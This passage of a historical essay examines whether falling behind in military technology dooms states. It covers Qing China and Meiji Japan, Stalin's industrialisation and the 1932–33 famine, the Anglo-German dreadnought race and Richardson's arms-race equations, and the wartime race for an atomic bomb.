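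Pressure alone did not produce adoption. Milner and Solstad expect foreign threats to make governments more willing to override opponents of new technology. Japan fits that well, but China does not, since it had lost two wars by 1860 and still hesitated for another 35 years.

### Why size might matter

Koyama and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which the same threat unifies a small country and divides a large one. In the model, a country is a line with taxpayers spread evenly along it. A foreign threat strikes at one end or both and weakens as it moves inland. A government builds state capacity, roughly its ability to defend and administer territory, which is strongest at the government's base and fades with distance. The cost of state capacity rises with the square of its strength. A government that leaves more than a short stretch of the line unprotected falls to a revolution.

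The numerical example gives Japan a length of 2 and China a length of 18, for the 18 provinces of China proper. Each unit of length yields 10 in tax. A threat loses 4 points of strength per unit of distance, and a government's capacity loses 8. Running any government costs 10, plus a tenth of the square of its capacity, and people will tolerate an unprotected stretch of 0.4. The results below come from the model's formulas, with threat levels chosen for illustration.

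| Situation | Capacity a single government needs | Net revenue, one government | Combined net revenue, two governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, threat of 20 from one end | 18.4 | 136.1 | 126.1 |
| China, threat of 20 from both ends | 87.2 | −590.4 | 92.3 |
| Japan, threat of 5 from both ends | 8.2 | 3.3 | −2.3 |

In the model, if China has one dangerous frontier, it does best with a single government based nearby, roughly as it was when Beijing governed from near the northern steppe. If a second threat comes from the sea, a single government has to be based in the middle and still have a capacity of 18.4 near each frontier, 8.6 units away. It loses 68.8 points of capacity over that distance, so it must start with 87.2, and the expense, which rises with the square of starting capacity, is ruinous. Two governments, each guarding one frontier, can manage easily.

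Japan is so short from end to end that distance hardly matters. Splitting it would only add a second government to fund from the same small tax base, and both would run out of money, so Japan has to unite.

Koyama and colleagues then add reform to their model, which a government can carry out only where it has some capacity on the ground. Japan's single government already reaches every part of the country, so reform is worthwhile even for a modest gain. In divided China, the government guarding one end reaches only 2.7 of its 9 units. To cover the rest, it must raise its capacity from 18.4 to 43.6, which is worthwhile only if reform lifts income per unit from 10 to more than about 27. A great success, which they set at 30, would meet that threshold, but a small one, which they first set at 22.5 and later at 15, would not. Officials who disagreed about the odds of a great success could therefore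 reasonably disagree about reform.

Countries below a certain size can't pay for their defence under any arrangement. Koyama and colleagues give Korea, Vietnam and Sulu as examples, all of which lost their independence. Refusing to modernise can hardly have caused the fall of a country that would have fallen anyway.

Some of the history fits the model well. In 1874 senior Chinese officials argued over whether to defend the land frontier or the coast first. The court gave the coastal governors more responsibility, but it distrusted them and quietly encouraged scholars to attack them. The court had some reason to distrust provincial power, since provincial assemblies helped bring down the dynasty in 1911–12.

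The model is weakest on the cause of decentralisation, which it attributes to foreign threats on two frontiers. In China the decisive push came from the Taiping Rebellion, which forced the court to let provincial leaders raise their own armies and taxes. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge the rebellion's role, but it suggests that foreign threats mattered less than their model implies. They also assume that reform succeeds wherever a government has enough capacity, which is optimistic.

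### What the elites believed

Haym and Motin start from the political scientist Barry Posen's blunt version of the develop-or-die claim, "Those who fail to imitate are unlikely to survive," and ask why some states then imitate so slowly. They argue that a state that has long been on top trusts the methods that seemed to put it there, while a state with a long history of weakness has less to unlearn. The dominant state's leaders are slow to see that they need to change, and its officials resist when the leaders finally see it.

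China had dominated East Asia for centuries. In the 1860s the prevailing view among Chinese conservatives was that China could beat the Europeans if it wished to, and had lost only because Beijing had held back. Japan's new rulers had no such confidence. Many of them came from Satsuma and Chōshū, domains that Western warships had bombarded, and the emperor's Charter Oath of 1868 promised to seek knowledge "throughout the world".

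Haym and Motin also argue that, judging by geography, China should have felt more urgency than Japan, because it had long land borders with expanding empires while Japan was surrounded by sea. Koyama and colleagues could reply that China's exposure supports their argument, because threats from several directions made a united response harder. But their model does not explain why Chinese officials misread their own defeats, and Haym and Motin's theory does.

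Haym and Motin say their theory predicts no comparable resistance from Japan's leaders and elites, but there was a good deal of it. The country went through a civil war, and Saigō Takamori, one of the heroes of the restoration, died in the Satsuma Rebellion against the government he had helped create. They treat this as a dispute that the new elite managed to settle. That is reasonable, but it suggests that elite cohesion was partly a result of the new elite's victory.

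Comparing Japan and China cannot settle the argument, because China was both larger and long dominant, and either could explain the difference. A better test would be a large country with a long history of weakness, or a small one with a long history of dominance. Koyama and colleagues cite the collapse of the Russian and Ottoman empires as further support, but both had long been great powers, so these cases have the same problem.

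### The war of 1894–95

When China and Japan went to war in 1894, China had modern ships. Its coastal officials had spent decades on new fleets, shipyards and arsenals. Japan defeated China's navy and army, and China ceded Taiwan and paid a huge indemnity.

The earlier reforms suggest why owning military hardware had not made China strong. China had no central system for funding its forces, so even the Fuzhou Shipyard, one of the movement's main achievements, depended on improvised local financing. Separate officials oversaw the northern and southern coasts. China also trailed Japan in railways, telegraphs, post offices and the use of steamships, all of which help a government move troops, orders and money. But this explanation is based on institutions, and Koyama and colleagues do not examine the battles themselves, where training, command and luck may have mattered as much.

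China was badly placed under the five conditions. Western arms gave a large advantage, rivals already had them and used them, and no agreement restrained anyone. China's main substitute protection was its size, which made it hard to overrun completely. That helps explain why it suffered displacement rather than elimination, losing territory, money and control over its tariffs but remaining a state.

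After 1895, and more seriously after foreign armies invaded in 1900, the Qing court adopted reforms like Japan's, including provincial assemblies that later turned against it. The dynasty fell in 1912. In Japan, the Tokugawa had fallen in 1868, after years in which they had to let the lords rearm. The "develop or die" claim therefore looks stronger for ruling houses than for countries, although in both cases the attempt to catch up helped bring the rulers down.

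Japan shows that a late adopter can catch up. It defeated China about forty years after Perry's arrival, and Russia in 1905. Because of its two centuries of isolation, it had to accept some humiliating treaties and Western ships bombarded two of its domains, but it kept its independence. It had advantages that other late adopters might lack. Western countries were willing to train its soldiers and teach its students, and none tried to conquer it while it was learning.

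## Soviet industrialisation and the threat of invasion, 1928–1945

Few rulers have stated the develop-or-die claim as bluntly as Stalin (1931) did in *The Tasks of Business Executives*, a speech to factory directors, engineers and officials in Moscow on 4 February 1931. He said that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." Germany invaded in June 1941, four months after the ten years had passed.

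Stalin was answering people who wanted to slow industrialisation. Managers had promised to raise industrial output by 31 to 32% in 1930 and had achieved 25%, and the plan for 1931 demanded 45%. He said that those who fall behind get beaten, and listed the powers that had beaten old Russia because it was backward, from the Mongol khans to Japan, which had defeated it in 1905 after the Meiji reforms. His list omits Russia's gains. Two years after losing the Crimean War to Britain and France in 1856, Russia took a large territory from China, and it grew into the largest country in the world despite its defeats. Its backwardness led to displacement rather than elimination, at least after the Mongols.

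The invasion makes the speech look more prophetic than it was. Hitler was not yet in power in 1931, and Stalin spoke of capitalist countries in general. He also said there was a more important reason for haste, which was that Soviet success would help the revolution abroad. Still, the fear of war was probably genuine. Western writers mostly explained the emphasis on heavy industry as a strategy for faster growth, which they credited to the Soviet economists Preobrazhensky and Feldman. Kontorovich (2015), in *The Military Origins of Soviet Industrialization*, found no support for this in Soviet sources and argued for a military origin instead. Harrison (2008), in *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime*, describes the command economy as a remedy for two weaknesses that had ruined Russia in the First World War. Russia had too few factories, and its peasants had stopped trading with the towns.

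### Steel, tractors and grain

For most of the 1920s, under the New Economic Policy (NEP), peasants farmed their own plots and sold grain on the market. The First Five-Year Plan, which began in 1928, moved investment into steel, machinery and electric power. From the end of 1929 the government forced peasants into collective farms, which had to deliver grain at low prices. The state sold food to townspeople at much higher prices and took the difference as a tax, which helped pay for the new factories. It also exported grain to buy foreign machines.

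Much of the technology was American. Albert Kahn's Detroit architecture firm designed the tractor plants at Stalingrad and Chelyabinsk, and American engineers planned the steelworks at Magnitogorsk in the Urals on the model of the one at Gary, Indiana. So the Soviet Union, like Meiji Japan, was mostly adopting technology rather than developing it. Western firms were willing to sell it even while Stalin warned his managers about the capitalist countries.

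Soviet steel output rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to 18 million in 1940. Tractor output rose from just over 1,000 in 1928 to about 50,000 in 1932. Soviet factories made almost no tanks in 1928 and nearly 3,000 in 1940. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that between 1928 and 1940 electricity output rose ninefold, machine-tool output rose twentyfold, and agriculture's share of the labour force fell from 74% to 54%.

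Peasants suffered most. Many slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, harvests fell, and officials kept taking grain from villages that had nothing left to eat. Between 5 and 8 million people died in the famine of 1932–33, most of them in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia. The government still exported about 1.7 million tonnes of grain in 1932, enough to give more than 4 million people a kilogram a day for a year. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* that the country had 2,022 calories of food per person per day in 1932, almost exactly the same as in 1929, when there was no famine. He concludes that people starved because of how the government chose to distribute food.

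### Other routes to 1940

Allen's paper summarises his book *Farm to Factory* (2003), in which he used a fifty-equation model to estimate how the Soviet economy would have grown under other policies. He varied the share of producer goods, such as steel and machinery, that went into making more producer goods, which was 7% in the 1920s and 23% in the mid-1930s. He also varied the farming system and the way factories hired. Under a "hard budget", a factory hires only workers whose output covers their wages. Under a "soft budget", it hires whoever it needs to meet its output target, and the state covers the losses.

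| Policy | Simulated 1939 GDP with 7% reinvested | Simulated 1939 GDP with 23% reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| Market farming, hard budgets | 240.6 | 290.3 |
| Market farming, soft budgets (NEP) | 284.8 | 348.3 |
| Collective farming, soft budgets | 270.1 | 364.6 |

Actual Soviet GDP, in 1937 roubles, rose from 200.9 billion in 1928 to 344.9 billion in 1939. In simulations with market farming and hard budgets, moving investment into heavy industry raises GDP by 21%, and switching to soft budgets adds another 20%. Soft budgets help because they let factories employ people who produce less than their wages. The countryside had more people than it needed, so a farmhand who had added almost nothing there could still add more in a factory.

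Collectivisation adds only 5% more, mainly by driving peasants into the towns, and at the lower rate of investment it makes the economy smaller. Even the 5% is doubtful, because the simulation of actual Soviet policy overshoots the real 1939 figure by 19.7 billion roubles, more than the 16.3 billion that Allen attributes to collectivisation. His NEP figures are also weak because they depend partly on his assumption that farm output would have grown steadily if the government had left the peasants alone. Defenders of collectivisation argued that under the NEP peasants were selling too little grain to feed the growing towns.

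Allen also concludes that the Soviet Union did not need to export wheat and import machinery to grow rapidly, because it could use the output of its producer-goods industry to expand that industry. If he is right, one of the main justifications for taking the peasants' grain fails. It is less clear how soon Soviet engineers could have built modern tractor plants without American designs.

Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski compared Stalin's results with what the tsarist economy might have achieved if it had survived. Their model in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2017) divides the economy into agriculture and everything else, and measures how far each departs from a market without obstacles. For example, urban wages were about twice as high as rural wages between 1885 and 1913. Free movement of workers should have narrowed this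 gap, so they count it as a barrier, whatever its cause. They estimated such barriers for the tsarist period and projected the economy forward from 1913. For the Soviet period, they calculated the barriers that would have led a market economy to produce the same results.

In Broadstreet's interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Guriev explained findings that Stalin's policies moved workers out of farming very effectively but damaged productivity in both farming and industry, so the Soviet economy only slightly outperformed the tsarist trend. If tsarist industry had been free of monopolies and barriers to new firms, GDP per head in 1940 would have been about 50% higher.

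Guriev also showed why moving workers to factories had looked so promising. By his figures, 87% of workers were in agriculture at the start but produced only 48% of GDP, so each 1% of the workforce produced about 0.55% of GDP on farms and 4% elsewhere. Moving 20% of the workforce would have raised GDP by 69% if productivity in each sector had stayed constant, which Guriev says it did not. With the 74% agricultural share that he and his colleagues gave in 2012, the same calculation gives a gain of only 27%.

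They also compare Russia with Japan. The two countries had similar GDP per head and similar barriers from 1885 to 1913, but Japan reduced its barriers between the wars. The model suggests that Russia would have done substantially better with Japan's policies than it did under Stalin.

Allen doubts that the tsarist trend would have lasted. More than half of the late empire's growth came from farming and shipping grain, and that growth depended on a world wheat price that rose from 1896 to 1913 and later collapsed. Between the wars, Australia stagnated and Argentina declined. Allen calls Japan's success unique and thinks Russia would more probably have resembled Latin America or India. This is a serious objection to extending a trend from 1913 across the Depression, although it is based on comparisons between countries, not on Allen's simulations. The Japanese comparison has a different problem,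 because an economic model cannot show whether any Russian government would have adopted Japan's policies.

Allen and Guriev disagree less about the NEP. In Allen's simulation, an NEP economy with heavy investment has a GDP about 1% above the actual figure in 1939. Guriev goes further, saying that continuing the NEP would have substantially outperformed Stalin's policies, but he and his colleagues reported this only in a working paper, not in the published article. A commentary in Brave New Europe argues that a continued NEP could have built the industry in time, citing China's growth in the first fifteen years of its market reforms. The comparison is rather generous to the NEP, since China could trade with a far more open world economy than the Soviet Union could in the 1930s.

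### Factories in the war

These studies mostly measure GDP, which is an imperfect guide to whether a country can survive an invasion. Two economies of the same size could differ greatly in how many tanks they could build and how far their factories were from the border.

Germany attacked on 22 June 1941. By November its armies held territory that had produced more than half of the Soviet Union's coal and steel. Harrison, in *The USSR and Total War*, finds it surprising that the Soviet economy did not collapse in 1942. Russia's economy had broken down in the First World War, when, as Harrison notes, the country faced only a small part of Germany's military strength.

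In the second half of 1941 the government moved about 1,500 large factories east by rail, many of them to the Urals. Workers and machines from Leningrad and Kharkov went to the tractor plant at Chelyabinsk, which began to make tanks. The relocated factories needed steel, coal and power, and the east had some of these because of decisions the government had made a decade earlier. Stalin mentioned in his 1931 speech that officials had argued the previous year over whether to build a second coal and steel base, which came to include Magnitogorsk. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* calls the Magnitogorsk works a "priceless asset" in the war, and criticises the analysis by Cheremukhin and his colleagues for giving them no special credit.

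The Soviet Union built about 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1942, more than twice as many as Germany. Harrison attributes the Red Army's supply of weapons to specialised mass-production plants created by prewar industrialisation. He considers the Soviet Union one of only two major economies that mastered mass production during the war.

Allied aid came to roughly 5% of Soviet national output in 1942 and 10% in each of the next two years. It included about 400,000 American trucks and jeeps, as well as food, locomotives and aviation fuel. Most of it arrived after the Red Army had stopped the Germans outside Moscow and at Stalingrad, so it probably did more to speed the Soviet advance than to prevent defeat in 1941.

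But these percentages may understate the importance of aid in 1942. When soldiers and workers expect defeat, some desert or hoard food, which makes defeat more likely. A little extra food can therefore matter a great deal when an economy is close to collapse. Harrison models such a collapse and considers the effects of choices by Stalin, Hitler and Roosevelt. Hitler's policies may have helped hold the Soviet war effort together, because people who knew how the Germans treated occupied territory had little to hope for from surrender.

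The war killed 27 to 28 million Soviet citizens, about one in seven of the prewar population, according to estimates Harrison cites in *Barbarossa*.

### The need for industry and the need for Stalin's programme

In his speech, Stalin conflated whether the country needed heavy industry to survive with whether it needed his programme to build that industry.

The case for heavy industry is strong under the five conditions. Tanks, artillery and aircraft gave a large advantage, Germany had them, and it used them to try to build an empire on Soviet land. The non-aggression pact of August 1939 failed to prevent this, since Germany broke it after 22 months.

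It is harder to judge whether something other than heavy industry could have protected the Soviet Union. Harrison (1998) stresses the country's size, which provided a larger pool of soldiers, a wider range of minerals and industries, and less need for foreign supplies. But Russia had also been enormous in 1917 and still collapsed. Britain and the United States could send supplies, but only if there was still a Soviet army to receive them. Without heavy industry, the Soviet Union would therefore probably have lost, and Germany aimed to eliminate it. Heavy industry did not guarantee survival, though. Germany defeated France, a wealthy industrial country, in six weeks in 1940.

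Stalin's case for industrialising quickly is also reasonable. In Allen's model, an NEP economy that kept reinvesting at the rate of the 1920s would have had a 1939 GDP about 17% lower than the actual figure, and presumably much less capacity to make weapons. Nikolai Bukharin, the leading opponent of forced collectivisation within the party, also wanted heavy industry but wanted to build it more slowly, which might have left the country with too little by 1941.

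The case for collectivisation is much weaker. In the same model, an NEP economy that invested as heavily as Stalin's did reaches almost the same GDP, so the country could probably have built its steelworks without the famine. The best argument for collective farms is that independent peasants might have stopped selling food to the towns in 1942, as they had in the First World War, while collective farms had little power to refuse. Allen's simulations end in 1939, so they do not test this. The government could have requisitioned food from independent peasants once the war began, but when the Bolsheviks did this during the civil war of 1918–21, peasants responded by sowing less.

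Even if that argument is right, it justifies at most some control over grain in wartime, not the export of grain in 1932 while the people who had grown it were starving.

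## The battleship race between Britain and Germany, 1906–1914

Britain was well ahead of its rivals when it began the dreadnought race, unlike the Soviet Union when Stalin demanded haste. *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (Brose 2014) counts 39 British battleships and 24 German ones in 1904, including those under construction. In February 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, which made every existing battleship obsolete, including those in Britain's own fleet, the largest in the world.

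A typical battleship of the time carried four 12-inch guns and various smaller ones. Its piston engines gave it a top speed of about 18 knots, but they were liable to break down if it held that speed for long. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, and its turbines could drive it at almost 21 knots continuously.

### Why Britain went first

*Dreadnought, HMS* (Abbatiello, 2016) reports that the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, had learned that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning battleships armed only with big guns, and wanted to get ahead of them. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, Japan began building its own, the Satsuma, five months before work started on Dreadnought in October 1905.

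If a rival is about to introduce a better ship, a country's old fleet will soon lose its value whatever that country does, and holding back only means starting the next contest from behind. On this argument, Britain was going to lose its lead in old battleships anyway, so it wasn't giving that lead up.

The argument depends on how quickly the leader could catch up if it waited. The Admiralty's traditional policy was to let other navies innovate and then outbuild them. In a 2007 article summarised in Ross's *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, the historian John Brooks argues that Britain should have kept to this policy. Building times support his view, since Britain completed Dreadnought in 14 months, while the first two American ships of the type took from December 1906 to early 1910. Britain could probably have waited until a foreign ship was under construction and still finished first. It might have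 taken longer than 14 months, though, because the builders of Dreadnought used guns and turrets intended for other ships.

Germany's timing also supports Brooks. Japan had been Britain's ally since 1902, so the Satsuma was not much of a threat. In autumn 1905, after its attaché in London reported the British plans, the German navy decided to build ships of the new type. Britain may therefore have sped up Germany's building program, which it needed to delay more than Japan's.

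Ross replies that Brooks misunderstands the aims of Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy. Fisher was under pressure to save money and thought torpedoes were making battleships useless. He wanted submarines to guard British waters, and fast, lightly armoured ships with big guns, later called battlecruisers, to protect trade around the world. His programme for 1905–06 had four battlecruisers, later cut to three, and only one battleship. Ross suggests that Dreadnought was partly a demonstration of the new turbines for people who still measured naval power in battleships, and that Fisher built it fast to stun rivals into hesitating. Ross's account explains Fisher's choice better than simple fear of Germany, but it doesn't fully answer Brooks, because the battlecruiser was also a new type that other navies would want to copy.

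### Moves and countermoves

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz ran Germany's naval programme. Under its first two navy laws, in 1898 and 1900, he aimed to build a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, explains that Tirpitz wanted a real chance of winning a defensive war in the North Sea, and expected that chance to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power.

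After Dreadnought, a navy law of 1906 committed Germany to building three large ships of the new types a year. Britain was slow to react. In December 1907 the Admiralty proposed starting only one dreadnought and one armoured cruiser the following year. But in March 1908 Germany raised its rate to four ships a year for the next four years, and that autumn a British attaché reported that it was secretly building an extra battleship. In fact, a shipyard in Danzig had asked for a contract early to avoid laying off workers.

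The Admiralty now asked for at least six dreadnoughts. The Conservative opposition wanted eight, and its supporters chanted "We want eight and we won't wait". In February 1909 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, settled on four ships that year and four more by spring 1910 if Britain needed them. Parliament approved the money for all eight in April 1910, after a general election and a fight with the House of Lords over new taxes.

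Both governments also tried to negotiate. In 1909 Germany offered to build more slowly if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war on the continent. Britain wanted the slowdown first and refused to promise neutrality, since that would let Germany defeat France and Russia. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912, but the talks failed over the same disagreement, and Germany passed another navy law that year.

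A slowdown that kept the ratio of ships the same would have saved both countries money, as mutual restraint does in the prisoner's dilemma in section 1. But they disagreed about what the ratio should be. Britain wanted to keep clear superiority for less money, while Germany wanted either to reduce that superiority or to get something in return for accepting it. Bönker thinks the talks could never have succeeded.

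Brose's budget figures show how differently the race weighed on the two countries:

| | Britain 1904 | Britain 1913 | Germany 1904 | Germany 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy (£ million) | 36.8 | 48.8 | 10.7 | 23.8 |
| Army (£ million) | 29.2 | 28.3 | 36.6 | 78.3 |
| Navy's share of the two | 56% | 63% | 23% | 23% |

Germany more than doubled its naval spending but still spent less than half as much as Britain. The navy's share of German military spending was no higher in 1913 than in 1904, because army spending had doubled too.

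When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service and Germany had 17, according to Abbatiello. Including unfinished ships, Bönker gives Britain 45 and Germany 26, while Brose's figures add up to 37 and 26. By Brose's count, Germany had slightly exceeded Tirpitz's target of two-thirds of Britain's strength, but by then it also faced the dreadnoughts that France and Russia were building.

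### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, tried to describe this kind of exchange mathematically. Let *x* be the level of arms on one side and *y* the level on the other. The equations give the rate at which each level changes:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The first term is the reaction to the other side's arms, so a large *k* means the first side responds strongly. The second term is the burden of the first side's own arms, which holds it back. The last, *g*, is a fixed grievance or ambition that makes it arm even against an unarmed rival. A negative *g* represents goodwill. The second equation works the same way for the other side.

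The race runs away when *kl* is greater than *αβ*, provided that grievances push both sides upwards. If *y* stays fixed, the first side stops growing when its burden balances the other two terms, at *x* = (*k*/*α*)*y* + *g*/*α*. So if the second side adds one ship, the first eventually adds *k*/*α* ships. The second side answers each of those with *l*/*β* ships, which makes *kl*/*αβ* in total. If that number is below 1, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the race settles, whereas above 1 each round is larger. The size of the grievances does not affect whether the race runs away, but it helps determine the level at which a race settles.

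Suppose both sides start with arms worth 10, with a burden coefficient of 0.5 and a grievance of 4. In one race each side's reaction coefficient is 0.3, and in the other it is 0.6. In the first year, each side in the first race grows by 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 + 4 = 2, and each side in the second grows by 5. Calculating in steps of a year gives these levels for each side:

| Year | Reaction 0.3 | Reaction 0.6 |
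|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 40.5 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 89.7 |

The first race slows as it approaches 20 ships, where the burden offsets the reaction and the grievance combined. In that race, one extra ship leads its builder to add only 0.36 of another. In the second race, one extra ship leads its builder to add 1.44 more, and there is no level at which the two sides stop.

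Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. If both sides have the same coefficients, adding the two equations makes the growth of the combined budget a linear function of its size. The combined budget was £199.2 million in 1909, then £204.8, £214.9, £238.7 and £289.0 million in the years to 1913, so the yearly increases were £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million. The best line through these points puts the yearly increase at 0.73 times the amount by which the budget exceeds £195 million. For the last interval, when the budget averaged about £263.9 million, the line gives an increase of £50.3 million, which matches the actual increase. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson as "incredulous" at how well the line fitted.

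A line through four points is weak evidence, and adding the two sides together hides whether either was responding to the other. The line also implies that the combined budget would have shrunk if it had started below £195 million, only about 2% less than the 1909 figure. It is hard to believe that Europe was so close to disarming. Such a threshold also requires goodwill to outweigh grievances. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, a 1938 note in Nature, Richardson dealt with this by redefining *x* as threats minus cooperation, counting trade, travel and correspondence as cooperation. This is reasonable, but it makes *x* much harder to measure than a budget.

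Those figures also leave out Britain, so the famous fit does not cover the battleship race. The equations do capture some of that race, such as Britain's move from two large ships to eight after the German law of 1908, but not its end, when Germany cut its shipbuilding budgets by 15% after 1911. With fixed coefficients, if both sides' spending is rising, one side's cannot start to fall while the other's is still growing, because the rival's growth would push it up again as soon as its own growth reached zero. Germany could cut its budgets because it had other enemies and an army that needed the money, and the equations include neither.

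### Germany turns back to its army

After wars in the Balkans in 1912–13, the German government expected to fight on land. Russia was rebuilding its army after losing to Japan in 1905. German army spending rose by half between 1912 and 1913. Germany would have had difficulty paying for a large fleet as well, because until 1913 its national government could tax only consumption and had to borrow to pay for half of its dreadnoughts. Britain, by contrast, could tax incomes and wealth. Tirpitz admitted in October 1913 that his fleet policy might have been in vain, although Bönker writes that naval leaders never really accepted that they had lost.

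German leaders had long feared a surprise British attack on their fleet in harbour, like the one that crippled the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. Britain had enough ships to try this but did not, either while the German fleet was growing or after Germany stopped trying to catch up. This is only modest evidence against the develop-or-die claim, because war began less than three years after Germany stopped, and Germany still had the second-largest fleet in Europe.

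Britain used its naval superiority to blockade Germany once the war began. More battleships might have helped Germany break the blockade, but Germany had already found that Britain could outbuild it. German submarines threatened British shipping far more than the German battle fleet did.

### The race and the war

Historians disagree about how far the race contributed to the war of 1914. Bönker argues that the race did not cause the decision for war, because Britain had won it early and diplomats had learned to set it aside. But he thinks it left both countries more hostile, and that losing it fed a panic among German leaders about their country's future, which made them readier to risk war. He notes that many historians of the Royal Navy now doubt that Germany was as central to British naval policy as older accounts suggest.

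Brose gives the race a more direct role, arguing that fear of German sea power drew Britain into the war. If Britain had stayed out, Germany could have destroyed the French fleet and controlled the Channel coast. He adds that in early August 1914 Britain seized two dreadnoughts that British yards had built for Turkey, which angered Turkish leaders and helped bring Turkey into the war on Germany's side.

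The seizure is good evidence that battleships mattered to Turkey's decision, although Turkey had already negotiated an alliance with Germany in July. The argument about Britain is less certain. British leaders would have had reason to fear a German victory over France even if Germany had built far fewer battleships. British and French officers had also begun planning together during the Moroccan crisis of 1905–06, when the dreadnought race had barely started.

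The arms race on land was more clearly connected to Germany's decision to go to war. In June 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 45%, to about 1.9 million men, by 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, thought Germany would soon be unable to win and said of a war, "the sooner, the better for us." Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the former chancellor, admitted after the war that it had been in a way preventive, though it is unknown whether Russia would have attacked in 1917. The belief that falling behind is fatal can therefore lead a state to attack as well as to arm.

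### What each country stood to lose

Britain had good reason to build dreadnoughts. It imported more than half of its food, the ships gave a large advantage in battle, and Germany was building them partly to extract concessions. No agreement restrained either side. Fisher's submarines might have stopped an invasion, but in 1906 they could not have protected merchant ships across the world. These are reasons for matching Germany, however, and they would have been almost as strong if Britain had waited for another country to build the first dreadnought.

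Germany had a much weaker case for joining the race. Its army was its main protection, and Britain had shown little sign of attacking. Tirpitz meant his fleet to make Britain more accommodating, but it helped push Britain towards France and Russia, so the race probably made Germany less safe.

France and Russia fell far behind in dreadnoughts. Brose lists four completed French ships in 1914 and no Russian ones. France compensated by dividing naval duties with Britain, whose fleet guarded the Channel while most French warships went to the Mediterranean.

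## The atomic bomb and the missile gap: races against rivals who were not racing

Britain and Germany could roughly count each other's battleships, but in two later races American scientists and officials could not see what their rival was building. Nazi Germany had decided not to attempt an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union of the late 1950s had decided to deploy only a handful of its first long-range missiles. The Americans learned of these decisions only after they had begun to race.

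### The German bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists soon saw that each splitting atom might set off others, in a chain reaction that could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a single uranium bomb, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the whole port. They called this uncertain, and they had little evidence about Germany. In the letter, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reprints, they mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

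Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. The programme, later called the Manhattan Project, cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year.

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work, but he reasoned that German physicists probably knew what the Americans knew, which was largely true, and assumed that they would act on it the same way. The warning also suited him because he wanted the American project to go faster.

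In the same month, German leaders decided against building a bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists who advised him expected one to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the workers and materials. They also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed. Germany kept a modest research programme on reactors. So two groups of scientists who knew much the same physics reached opposite conclusions, and neither knew what the other had concluded.

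Allied officials were slow to give up the belief that they were racing Germany. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Its agents found it surprisingly easy to follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and they saw no sign of the industrial effort that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not rule it out until someone had accounted for repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race. When he spoke to some of them in June, he referred to the race in the past tense.

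In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, reported that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. His team had read captured papers, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. Groves did not accept this conclusion until the following spring, when Allied troops had seized the remaining German scientists and materials.

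Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, four decades later, he recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though he could not vouch for the exact words. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had given up its own bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. No other scientist resigned for this reason. Some colleagues wanted to find out whether the theory worked before they debated the bomb's use. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, in Rotblat's judgement, were content to let other people decide how their work was used.

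The project continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The first test took place in July, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bomb had been meant to deter another country's bomb, but Japan had none. Roosevelt's scientific adviser, Vannevar Bush, had told him in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind rather than Germany.

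### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. The Soviet Union first tested one in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. Americans began to fear a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles so large that an attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back.

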